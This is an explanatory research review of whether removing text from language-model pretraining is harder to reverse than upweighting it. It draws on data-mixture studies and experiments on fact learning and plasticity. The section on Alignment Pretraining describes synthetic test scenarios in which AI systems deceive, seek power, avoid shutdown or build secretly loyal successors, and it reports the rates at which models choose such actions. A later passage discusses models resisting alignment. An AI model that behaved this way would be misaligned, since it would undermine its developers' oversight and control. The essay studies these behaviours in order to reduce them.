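# Whether and why filtering text out of pretraining is harder to reverse than upweighting it

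## What do filtering and upweighting do, and what would count as reversing them?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from examples, which run to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers can act on their opinions about the content of these examples in two ways. They can filter, removing documents or single tokens that a word list or classifier flags, or they can upweight, raising the share of one kind of text by repeating it or adding more while leaving the other kinds in. Developers who change their opinions after training need to know how hard each method is to reverse.

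### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program feeds the model a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters in the same way, but on a smaller dataset, usually aimed at a task or a style of behaviour, such as answering questions in a conversation. Continued pretraining resumes next-token training on a large body of new text after the original pretraining has finished, normally before the fine-tuning that turns the model into an assistant.

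The Swiss Apertus models went through all of these. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, started from models already pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. They continued pretraining the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on roughly 159 billion. The last two counts include image and audio tokens; text-only documents made up about 2.4 trillion of the 4 trillion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives comparable figures for two other open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3.

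| Model | Pretraining | Continued pretraining or "midtraining" | Fine-tuning and other post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 15 trillion | about 4 trillion | 159 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |

The last stage takes 0.5% to 1% of what pretraining took. The middle stage ranges from 2.5% to 40%, partly because developers define its boundaries differently. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, classifies midtraining as a form of continued pretraining. Its schedule of about 600 billion tokens includes 9% to 13% replay, which is text from the earlier stage that keeps the model from forgetting what it learned there.

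This spread matters when someone says that "modest" later training will fix a mistake. The developer has largely budgeted already for a correction that fits into fine-tuning, but one the size of Apertus's continued pretraining would be a separate project.

### Removing text

The simplest filter is a word list. The first version of C4, a web corpus used to train many early language models, left out every page that contained any entry from a public list of obscene words (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*). Such a filter removes a page that contains a listed word even if the page only discusses abuse.

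A less blunt method is to score each document with a classifier and remove everything above a threshold. Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Longpre and colleagues used, returns a score between 0 and 1, and its documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the user's goals. The scores don't determine which threshold in that range to use, so the developer has to choose.

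With quality filters, developers usually specify what they want to keep instead, and discard the rest. For much of its multilingual web text, the Apertus team kept only the 10% of documents in each language that a quality classifier rated highest. Several earlier developers used Wikipedia and books as their examples of good text. Forum threads read differently from an encyclopedia, so a filter like this could remove a lot of informal writing even if nobody decided that informal writing is bad.

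Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a classifier that labels individual tokens, so a news story with one paragraph on a drug trial can lose that paragraph and stay in the corpus. They tried two variants. With loss masking, the model still receives the flagged tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder. When the two methods reduced performance in medicine equally, token filtering did less damage than document filtering to performance in the neighbouring field of biology.

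No filter of this kind reliably removes all the targeted text. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, which learned some basic French from scraps of French in those pages.

Companies that build the strongest models routinely filter their training data. OpenAI reports using safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content in training data in its system card for GPT-5.6. Its summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, published under EU rules, lists both quality and safety filtering of public datasets before training.

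Anthropic has described one experiment in more detail, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. On multiple-choice questions about such weapons, where guessing earns 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. The filter therefore removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Chen and colleagues say they ran the experiment at a medium model size, and they do not describe the training of any released model.

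### Giving text more weight

The direct way to upweight text is to repeat it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) assigns each quality level of web text a number of copies. In its example curve, the bottom 40% of documents get none and the top 5% get seven. The same team turned 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages into 152 billion tokens of training text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) similarly lists its data sources by number of epochs (passes through the text), with zero for sources the developers considered and left out. Described this way, filtering and upweighting both set how many times a text is used, and the dispute is about whether zero differs in kind from every other number.

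Repetition has limits. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), cites an experiment in which up to four passes over a dataset did only trivial harm compared with fresh text. The Olmo team capped its own repetition at seven. A developer who wants more than that has to collect more text or have another model write it.

### The claim, on one example

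Suppose a corpus has one trillion tokens, and 2% of them, or 20 billion, are informal online argument from forum threads and comment sections where strangers disagree about films or tax policy. One team regards this text as rude, repetitive noise and filters it all out. Another team upweights it to 10% because they regard it as the best available record of how people give each other reasons.

If the second team keeps the rest of its corpus unchanged, it needs about 109 billion tokens of argument, so it must repeat each thread between five and six times or find more threads. If it has to stay within one trillion tokens, argument takes up 100 billion of them and the rest of the corpus shrinks by about 8%, but no kind of text has to be removed entirely. A 10% share is not unusual, since Reddit supplies 11.9% of the tokens in the research corpus behind *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode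 Collapse* (2026).

Suppose both teams come to think they were wrong. The claim under test is that only the second team can correct its mistake with modest later training. The second team added about 89 billion tokens, while the first removed 20 billion, so if the claim is right, the size of the change can't be the reason.

The claim matters mainly because people disagree about what belongs in the data. Filtering tools reflect that disagreement. Longpre and colleagues point out that the training data for one such tool, Perspective, reflects the values of the people who annotated it. Most people would accept some filtering of text about weapons, but even there Chen and colleagues treat it as an open question how well a filter can target dangerous knowledge when the same science has legitimate uses. If mistakes in filtering are hard to undo and mistakes in upweighting are easy to undo, a developer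 who is unsure has a reason to keep the text, even text they would rather see less of. If both are easy to undo, that reason largely disappears, and the developer can choose based on which data make the better model.

### Four measures of restoration

Restoration means bringing a filtered model up to the level of an otherwise identical unfiltered model on a stated measure. This comparison requires paying for two pretraining runs, which is probably one reason researchers so often use small models. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. A filtered model can catch up on one measure and still lag on another, so the choice of measure matters as much as the result.

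**Held-out loss** is the average prediction error on text the model was not trained on. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all preceding tokens),

and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a gap of 0.1 means that the filtered model gives the true next token about 10% less probability, on a geometric average. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, define recovery this way: they count the fine-tuning tokens that bring a filtered model to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. The measure is sensitive and works on small models. But it averages over every token, and most tokens in a medical paper are ordinary words, so a model might close much of the gap by learning how such papers sound. Glarou and Jaggi therefore have good reason to report a separate loss on the correct answers to medical questions.

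**Recall of facts** is the model's ability to supply or pick out a correct answer, usually on exam questions. Scores need a correction for guessing. In the Anthropic figures, a fall of three percentage points is more substantial than it sounds, because guessing alone would score 25%, and only the score above that reflects recall.

**Recognition of a category** is the ability to tell its members from everything else, for instance medical text from other text. One measure of it is toxicity identification, which means judging whether a text is insulting, hateful or threatening. A filtered model can recognize a category even when it can't recall facts about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions, yet a simple classifier applied to their internal activations separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as it did for an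 unfiltered model. Filtering impaired finer distinctions more, and the same technique had difficulty separating neurology from infectious disease.

**Learning of related tasks** measures how well the model does after further training on something that draws on the removed domain. The researcher gives the filtered model and its twin the same fine-tuning, then compares their performance. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on models of protein sequences. A model trained without viral proteins still did worse on viral tasks after fine-tuning, but one retrained on the withheld data before fine-tuning showed no measurable gap.

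The four measures can give different results for the team that cut online argument to zero. Its model may learn to predict forum threads well but still not know what a common forum abbreviation stands for. It may learn the abbreviations but still confuse teasing with abuse. It may also pass all three of these tests but need many more examples than its twin before it can moderate a forum competently.

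Reversing upweighting has to be measured differently from reversing filtering, because the upweighted model isn't missing knowledge of argument. It may write too much like a forum, and it may be slightly worse at the kinds of text that were reduced to make room. The upweighting is reversed when the model's habits, and its loss on other text, return to those of a model trained with forum text at its original 2% share.

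### What reversal costs

The plainest unit of cost is the number of tokens of later training. Dividing by the tokens used in pretraining gives the share of the pretraining budget, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations, is roughly

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out the adjustments.

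These units can rank the same two training runs differently. Xu and colleagues continued pretraining their 8-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens, or 27% of its original budget, which took about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. Their 70-billion-parameter model received 2 trillion tokens, or 13% of its budget. That is about half as much by either measure, but it took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, more than four times as many as the smaller model's run and more than the smaller model's entire original pretraining. In the running example, one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model through the 20 billion withheld tokens would use 2% of the budget and about 10²¹ operations, though experiments would have to show whether one pass is enough.

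The cost of retraining from scratch is a rough upper limit on the cost of reversing either filtering or upweighting. Ettinger and colleagues put the full training of their 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The largest commercial models presumably cost far more. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights but doesn't have its training data can't retrain it from scratch, whatever their budget.

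Reversal also depends on whether suitable text is available, which no formula captures. The withheld text may be stored somewhere, or nobody may have kept it. Ettinger and colleagues released their pool of 9 trillion source tokens along with the 6 trillion they trained on, so outsiders can recover much of what the final selection left out. Permission to use text can also lapse. The Apertus team applies website owners' opt-outs to earlier copies of a page as well as new ones, so text that was open to use when a filter removed it may no longer be permitted when someone wants to restore it.

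## Why might missing text be harder to make up for than excess text?

If filtering is harder to reverse than upweighting, the reason may be that the first team's filtered model never learned how people argue online, while the second team's upweighted model learned it but does it too often. A simple probability model makes this idea precise, though it describes real training only loosely.

### A wrong weight and a missing component

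Treat the language model as a mixture of different kinds of text:

p(x) = Σ w_k p_k(x).

Here x is a whole document, p_k(x) is the probability that a text of kind k is exactly x, and w_k is the share of kind k. The shares add up to one. One component covers online argument, and others cover encyclopedia articles, recipes and so on. Upweighting changes w_k, while complete removal also deletes p_k.

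Going from 2% to 10% moves the odds on online argument from 1:49 to 1:9. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the change is

ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ 1.7 nats.

A little evidence cancels the upweighting. If each token of an encyclopedia article is, on average, 0.1 nats more probable under the encyclopedia component than under the argument component, then 17 tokens, about one sentence, offset the upweighting for that article. The harm is small in any case. Everything other than argument falls from 98% of the mixture to 90%, which lowers a document's log probability by at most ln(0.98/0.90), or 0.085 nats, regardless of its length.

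Now take a forum post. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

−ln p(x) ≤ −ln w_k − ln p_k(x).

As long as the component exists, a low weight therefore adds at most −ln w_k to the loss on each document, which is 3.9 nats at a 2% share. If the component is missing, the model has to predict the post with the nearest kind of text it does know, which adds loss on every token. At 0.1 nats per token, that adds 50 nats for a 500-token post and 500 nats for a 5,000-token thread. Raising w_k does not help, because there is no p_k for it to multiply. Someone has to train p_k to model that kind of text, including its abbreviations, running jokes and ways of conceding a point, and this may take millions of parameters, whereas w_k is a single number.

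This is probably the best short argument for the asymmetry, but it relies on two assumptions that gradient training doesn't satisfy.

How easily upweighting can be undone depends partly on how a learner revises the weight it gives to a kind of text. A Bayesian who knew that the true share of argument was either 2% or 10% could reach odds of 100 to 1 after about 90 documents. A Bayesian who instead estimated the share from every token seen so far would revise it very slowly. If 100 billion of the first trillion tokens were argument, that learner would need another 4 trillion tokens with no argument in them to bring the share back to 2%. Gradient training, unlike either Bayesian, starts each update from the current parameters and does nothing to protect what earlier text put there, so recent text tends to count for more than its share of the total. This helps a developer who wants to undo upweighting,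 but it also risks making the model forget other things it has learned.

The other assumption is that p_k stays the same when w_k changes. In a real network, all the components share the same parameters, and how well the model learns a component depends on its share of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025) mixed synthetic biographies into web text in varying proportions and trained small models on 32 billion tokens of each mixture. A 70-million-parameter model given 320,000 biographies memorized almost none when they made up 25% or less of the mixture, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model given 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

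Gu and colleagues attribute these jumps to limited capacity. Training uses a model's capacity where it reduces average loss most, so the model fits ordinary web text rather than a rare fact until that fact passes a threshold frequency. Their theory predicts that the threshold falls as a power of model size. They measured an exponent of 1.15, which means that a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer.

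These results weaken the contrast between filtering and upweighting. If a developer keeps a kind of text at a low share, the model may still never learn the rarer facts in it. Upweighting one kind of text within a fixed budget also makes everything else about 8% rarer in the running example. This presumably pushes a few facts below the threshold, so the model misses them much as if a filter had removed them. The mixture argument still describes typical cases, in which upweighting mostly changes weights and filtering mostly removes content.

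### How often a model has to see a fact

If the missing text is mostly facts, one can estimate what it takes to restore them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on synthetic biographies and calculated how much knowledge each had stored. Storage peaked at about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and was about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. Each biography holds 47.6 bits, excluding the name, so a 100-million-parameter model could store about 4 million biographies with 1,000 appearances per fact, or 2 million with 100.

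Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle for a removed domain. A million facts of ten bits each would take up less than 0.1% of what an 8-billion-parameter model can hold at 2 bits per parameter. The number of exposures is a more serious constraint. The tokens needed are roughly

facts × exposures per fact × tokens per exposure.

For the last factor, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, provide a realistic figure. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into pretraining text, at 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each of two languages, using varied passages that averaged about 20 tokens. With 20 tokens per exposure, the formula gives these totals:

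| Facts to restore | 20 exposures each | 100 exposures each | 1,000 exposures each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 million tokens | 20 million | 200 million |
| 1 million | 400 million | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| 100 million | 40 billion | 200 billion | 2 trillion |

A million facts at 1,000 exposures each come to 20 billion tokens, the same amount of text that the first team withheld and a little over half of what SmolLM3's developers used for all their post-training. Fewer exposures may be enough. In tests on single languages, Gaber and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. If the curve were exactly logarithmic, a model would make two thirds of the gain between the first exposure and the thousandth by the hundredth, with a tenth of the tokens.

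The table probably overstates how much training restoration takes with natural text, where one passage can carry several facts. Restoration also only requires the filtered model to match its unfiltered twin, which didn't learn every fact in the withheld text either. One pass through that text gives the filtered model the same exposures the twin had. The need for repetition is therefore enough to explain why a small fine-tuning set can't restore a large domain, but not why restoration would take more training than the twin's original training on that text.

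Missing text could be harder to make up for because the added exposures need to vary in wording. Allen-Zhu and Li found that one fixed wording per person reduced storage only slightly. However, they cite earlier work in which models trained that way could recite a biography but answer almost no questions about it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) also found that pairing each fact with few sentence templates impaired factual generalization. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models of 4 and 8 billion parameters learned facts either from one repeated statement or from varied restatements. Models trained on the repeated statement could often give approximately right answers to questions that applied or combined the facts, but they gave fewer strictly correct answers than models trained on restatements.

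How much variety helps seems to depend on the training set-up. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that verbatim repetition improved performance up to about 20 exposures and then sharply reduced it, while using nine paraphrases kept performance improving up to about 40. The benefit of paraphrasing appeared only in models of 7 billion parameters or more, and it nearly vanished with large batches, probably because each update then mixed in more general text. A developer who restores a small stock of documents by repeating them many times in small batches is therefore in the worst position.

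Dilution is the other complication. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, adding seven tokens of useless text for every useful one cut storage of the useful facts by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token shrank the reduction at 100 exposures to a factor of two. More exposures did not help in one case, however. Gu and colleagues extended training of the 70-million-parameter model, with biographies at 20% of the mixture, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero.

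Missing text is easier to restore when it is concentrated. When Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model with Wikipedia biographies at 10% of the mixture, discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding short, compressed versions of the biographies raised the number as much as twentyfold. This model was very small, and the threshold for the biographies' share of the mixture falls quickly with model size, so a large model would learn from a much smaller share.

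### Crowded internal directions

The filtered model may also have trouble distinguishing online argument from other things. Researchers studying language models' internals often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. There are usually more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and changing the activations along one direction also changes them along those it overlaps with.

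Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether rare features overlap more than common ones. For each feature i they took a direction v_i of length one and defined its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|.

Because the directions have length one, the product is the cosine of the angle between them. Zero means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and one means it lies along the same line as another feature. Li and colleagues take the absolute value because exactly opposite directions are as hard to change separately as identical ones.

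Their training data came from three Markov chains, simple random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The chains shared four symbols but had different transition probabilities, which gave 12 features in all. The model was a four-layer transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) whose main internal channel had only four dimensions. With N features and M dimensions, a geometric result called the Welch bound limits how far apart the directions can be:

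largest overlap ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)] = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43.

Li and colleagues made one of the three chains rarer than the others, by varying amounts, and trained ten models on each dataset. Features from the common chains had an entanglement of around 0.8, well above the minimum. Features from the rare chain started higher and dropped towards the same level as the researchers added data. An entanglement of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so even the common features in this small model were far from independent.

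This suggests that if filtering leaves a model with little online argument to learn from, the model may represent it with directions used mostly for other concepts, such as rudeness or informality. Later training would then have to separate argument from those concepts. Li and colleagues also tested real language models and found that adding toxic text made toxicity easier to detect internally, which is at least consistent with the toy result.

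The experiment is incomplete evidence about reversal. Each toy model trained on one fixed mixture, so we can't tell whether the directions separate just as easily when the missing data arrive late. A four-dimensional channel also crowds 12 features far more than a real model's thousands of dimensions would, although a real model has many more features to fit in. We consider this mechanism plausible but the least tested of those discussed here.

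### Does a model become worse at learning?

The argument so far assumes that a model learns from new text as well after pretraining as it does early in pretraining. If it doesn't, adding the missing text later could take more training than including it from the start.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for a decline inside the model. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which one can think of as a store of memory vectors. For every token the block computes a coefficient for each vector and adds the vectors up in those proportions. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of each coefficient over many tokens and divided by the total, so that the results q_i add up to one. Knowledge entropy is

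H = −Σ q_i log q_i,

summed over all the vectors in a layer and then over the layers. It is high when the model draws on many vectors about equally, and low when a few do most of the work.

In the open models OLMo 1B and 7B, knowledge entropy fell steadily throughout pretraining. Kim and colleagues took checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from different points in pretraining and trained each one further on biomedical abstracts. They inserted 130 passages of invented facts into this text, ten times each. Later checkpoints learned less from these passages and forgot more of what they already knew. Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining had the best overall results after the further training.

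Two quantities that both drift steadily during one training run will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other, so those correlations are weaker evidence of causation than they seem. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention on the final model. Scaling up the inputs to the least active half of its memory vectors improved both learning and retention, and scaling them down made both worse. But the modified model still fell short of a mid-training checkpoint with the same entropy, which suggests that low entropy is at most part of the cause.

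Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported a related problem in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it did up to 3% worse on the instruction-following test and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. They did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

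In controlled experiments with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, Springer and colleagues found that a fixed amount of random noise in the parameters and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) both did more damage the longer a model had trained. These results are stronger evidence that long-trained models are fragile than that they are bad at learning. When Springer and colleagues taught OLMo-1B to handle images, its score on the new task kept improving with longer pretraining, even as it forgot more of the old ones.

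Several replies in 2026 attribute much of the problem to training settings. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to the learning rate, which developers usually reduce towards the end of pretraining. In the two models they tested that were trained at a constant rate before the reduction, sharpness (how strongly a small change in the parameters affects the model's predictions) stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply as it was reduced. In one of them, SmolLM3, forgetting rose at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The reduction also can't be the full explanation, since Springer and colleagues reduced the rate to zero in all their controlled runs and still found that sensitivity grew with the number of tokens.

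Rofin and colleagues also describe overtrained models as more prone to learn new things and forget old ones, which contradicts half of what Kim and colleagues found. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through pretraining, also doesn't show a simple decline in learning. The share of facts learned was highest in the last 20,000 steps, and learning didn't follow the falling learning rate. The model had less time to forget facts it learned late, so this comparison may favour the end of training, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a model that has largely stopped learning.

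Developers can reduce the fragility. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that looks for parameter settings where small changes do little harm. The method cut forgetting by 80% in a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code. In a 1-billion-parameter model, using it only for a late stage of 50 billion tokens cut forgetting after mathematical fine-tuning by 31%. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final reduction in the learning rate also helped, even where they made the pretrained model slightly worse. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of up to 4 billion parameters adapted better to new tasks when trained with stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters during training. The best value was three to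 ten times the usual default.

Even so, fragility could contribute to the asymmetry. Watts and colleagues approximate the rise in loss on old text as

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature,

where distance is how far the later training moves the parameters and curvature is how steeply the old loss bends in that direction. Adjusting a weight presumably takes a short move, while learning a missing domain takes a longer one. If the second move were three times as long, it would cause nine times as much forgetting at the same curvature. The approximation holds only for small changes, and nobody in this group of studies compared the two kinds of correction directly. Still, it explains how a decline that affects every late correction could hurt the team that filtered more than the team that upweighted.

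### Leaks and neighbouring text

All these arguments are strongest when filtering removes all of the target text, which it rarely does. GPT-2 learned basic French from fragments, such as an English speaker switching to French for a sentence. A filter that classifies whole documents is unlikely to remove a page like that.

In the running example, a filter that caught 95% of online argument would let 1 billion tokens through, or about 0.1% of the remaining corpus. In the mixture formula, this lowers the log-odds by 3 nats, whereas removing all of the text would send them to minus infinity. The model would still have some text from which to learn the component, but rare expressions might barely appear in it. An expression that appeared 10,000 times in the full text would still appear about 500 times, while one that appeared 100 times would appear about five times. A model would probably still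 learn the general manner of forum argument and its most common vocabulary, but lose the details.

Leaks matter more when filtering is coarse. Rathi and Radford estimate that removing medical documents hurt their largest model's performance on medical text about as much as a 30-fold cut in training compute, while removing individual tokens was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut. They also warn that models which learn efficiently may pick up a capability from just a few mislabelled examples. Gu and colleagues' threshold suggests that larger models should learn more from such examples. But Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, so larger models gain more from having the full text than from leaks.

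Text on neighbouring subjects can also make up for some of what a filter removed. Gaber and colleagues measured an extreme case, in which a model sees a fact in one language and has to answer questions about it in another. In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, each exposure to a fact in the other language raised accuracy only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the language of the question. At 7 billion parameters the figure was 5.9%, so it took about 17 exposures in the other language to match one in the language of the question. The smaller bilingual model still predicted text slightly better than a model trained on only one language's half of the data, which suggests that neighbouring text can lower held-out loss while supplying almost none of the missing facts.

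The main barrier to transferring facts seems to be vocabulary. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to their tokens, and no facts transferred between the copies. When they forced matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, seeing a fact in the other copy counted for 83% as much as seeing it in the same copy. When the tokens shared a fifth, it counted for 9% as much.

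Online argument shares its tokens with the rest of written English, so the first team's model should do much better than one missing a language with its own script. It can still learn the plot of a film from reviews and the case for a tax from newspaper columns. But if an abbreviation appears only in forum threads, the model can't learn its meaning from any amount of newspaper text.

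## How easily can upweighting be undone?

The team that raised online argument to 10% of its corpus trained its model on the forum abbreviations many times. If the team changes its mind, it might want to change a default, so that the model stops sounding like a forum thread unless asked to. Or it might want to erase knowledge, so that the model no longer has anything it learned only from the extra threads.

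In the mixture formula, changing a default lowers the weight w_k without changing the component p_k, whereas erasing knowledge requires degrading p_k. Responses to neutral prompts show a model's default, but they can miss its knowledge, which may appear only when someone asks for it or trains the model on a task that uses it.

### Shifting a default with 1% of the tokens

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how training text about AI systems affects a model's behaviour when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents. They left this mixture unchanged for one model. For another, they removed most text about AI with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace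 it.

Two further models were trained on all the original text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. These documents showed AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. The systems behaved as their developers would want in one model's documents, and deceived people, sought power or avoided being shut down in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two actions, one aligned (in keeping with the developers' intentions) and one misaligned. In one question, the choice is between building a successor that shares the developers' goals and building one that is secretly loyal to the current model. Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and wrote the synthetic documents about the same situations. They drew the other 1,503 from textbook material and wrote no documents for them.

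All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens of conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the article questions. The models in the last two rows were trained on synthetic documents only during an extra billion tokens of continued pretraining.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
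|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Negative documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Positive documents at the end only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Negative documents at the end only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions. Positive documents cut that to 9%, filtering cut it to 31%, and negative documents raised it to 51%. On the textbook questions, positive documents cut the rate from 40% to 6%, filtering cut it to 22%, and negative documents left it at 40%. The positive documents therefore had an effect well beyond the situations they described, but the negative documents did not when they were spread through the whole of training. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% on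 the article questions may reflect chance more than a learned preference for misbehaving.

The last two rows are the best evidence that a little further training can change a model's defaults. The extra billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half replay, were about 0.2% of what the model had already trained on. Depending on which documents the researchers used, the same model ended up at 0.9% or 73.5%.

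### How strong each method is, and how reversible

Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones. The filter removed roughly 50 billion tokens, while the positive documents added 5.5 billion and had more than twice the effect. But this result only compares how strongly the two methods work, and a strong intervention can be easy or hard to reverse.

The comparison also favours the synthetic documents because Tice and colleagues had about 2,800 of them written for each article question. When they instead used fiction about admirable AI characters during midtraining, the effect was much smaller. A developer who upweights ordinary text, as in the online argument example, would probably get a weaker effect too.

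The effect of upweighting survived post-training better than the effect of filtering did, though this is only weak evidence about reversibility. Before post-training, the model with positive documents was 35.5 points better than the unfiltered model, and afterwards it was still 21.7 points better, so it kept about 60% of its advantage. The filtered model's advantage fell from 13.8 points to 4.1, so it kept about 30%. The second percentage is rough because the remaining gap is so small, and Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition. Their post-training also wasn't an attempt to reverse either intervention, since its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by users.

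After post-training, the effect of the negative documents varied with when the model had seen them. The model that saw them throughout training behaved better than the unfiltered model, while the models that saw them only late behaved worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as others have proposed for toxic text, but they acknowledge that they can't clearly explain the pattern.

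A direct test would be to train a model on positive documents throughout pretraining, then try to return it to the unfiltered model's behaviour. No model in the study was trained this way. The filtered model was given positive documents late in training, which brought it from 31% to 2.8%, nearly as low as the unfiltered model after the same treatment. Filtering out most text about AI therefore did not make this default much harder to change. The questions describe each situation in full, though, so a model can answer them without many of the facts that the filter removed.

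### Do models drift back?

If later training shifts a default, the shift may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and call this tendency elasticity. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, and derive a relation like the one for springs joined end to end:

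pull ∝ |D_i| × ΔD_KL(model, D_i).

Here |D_i| is the size of dataset i, and ΔD_KL is the change in the distance between the model's distribution and the dataset's. The pull is the same for every dataset, so the distance changes more for a smaller one. If a model is pretrained on a trillion tokens and corrected with a billion, a little further training on something else should worsen its fit to the correction data about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

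By this derivation, the team that upweighted argument would struggle to undo the change, because the extra threads are part of the trillion tokens, which outweigh the small dataset used to undo their effect. But the derivation ignores the order in which the model saw the data, and gradient training favours recent text, so the factor of 1,000 is a poor guide to practice.

In one test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on three successive portions of a dataset, saved a checkpoint after each, and trained the checkpoints on one another's answers. Training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one always gave a lower loss than the reverse, such as 0.159 against 0.202 in one comparison with Llama 2 7B. Some of the gaps were tiny, and the lower loss may only mean that earlier checkpoints give more predictable answers.

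In the other test, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more good examples behaved better before the second round of training but deteriorated faster during it. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This shows that a little contrary data can undo fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a model reverts without such data.

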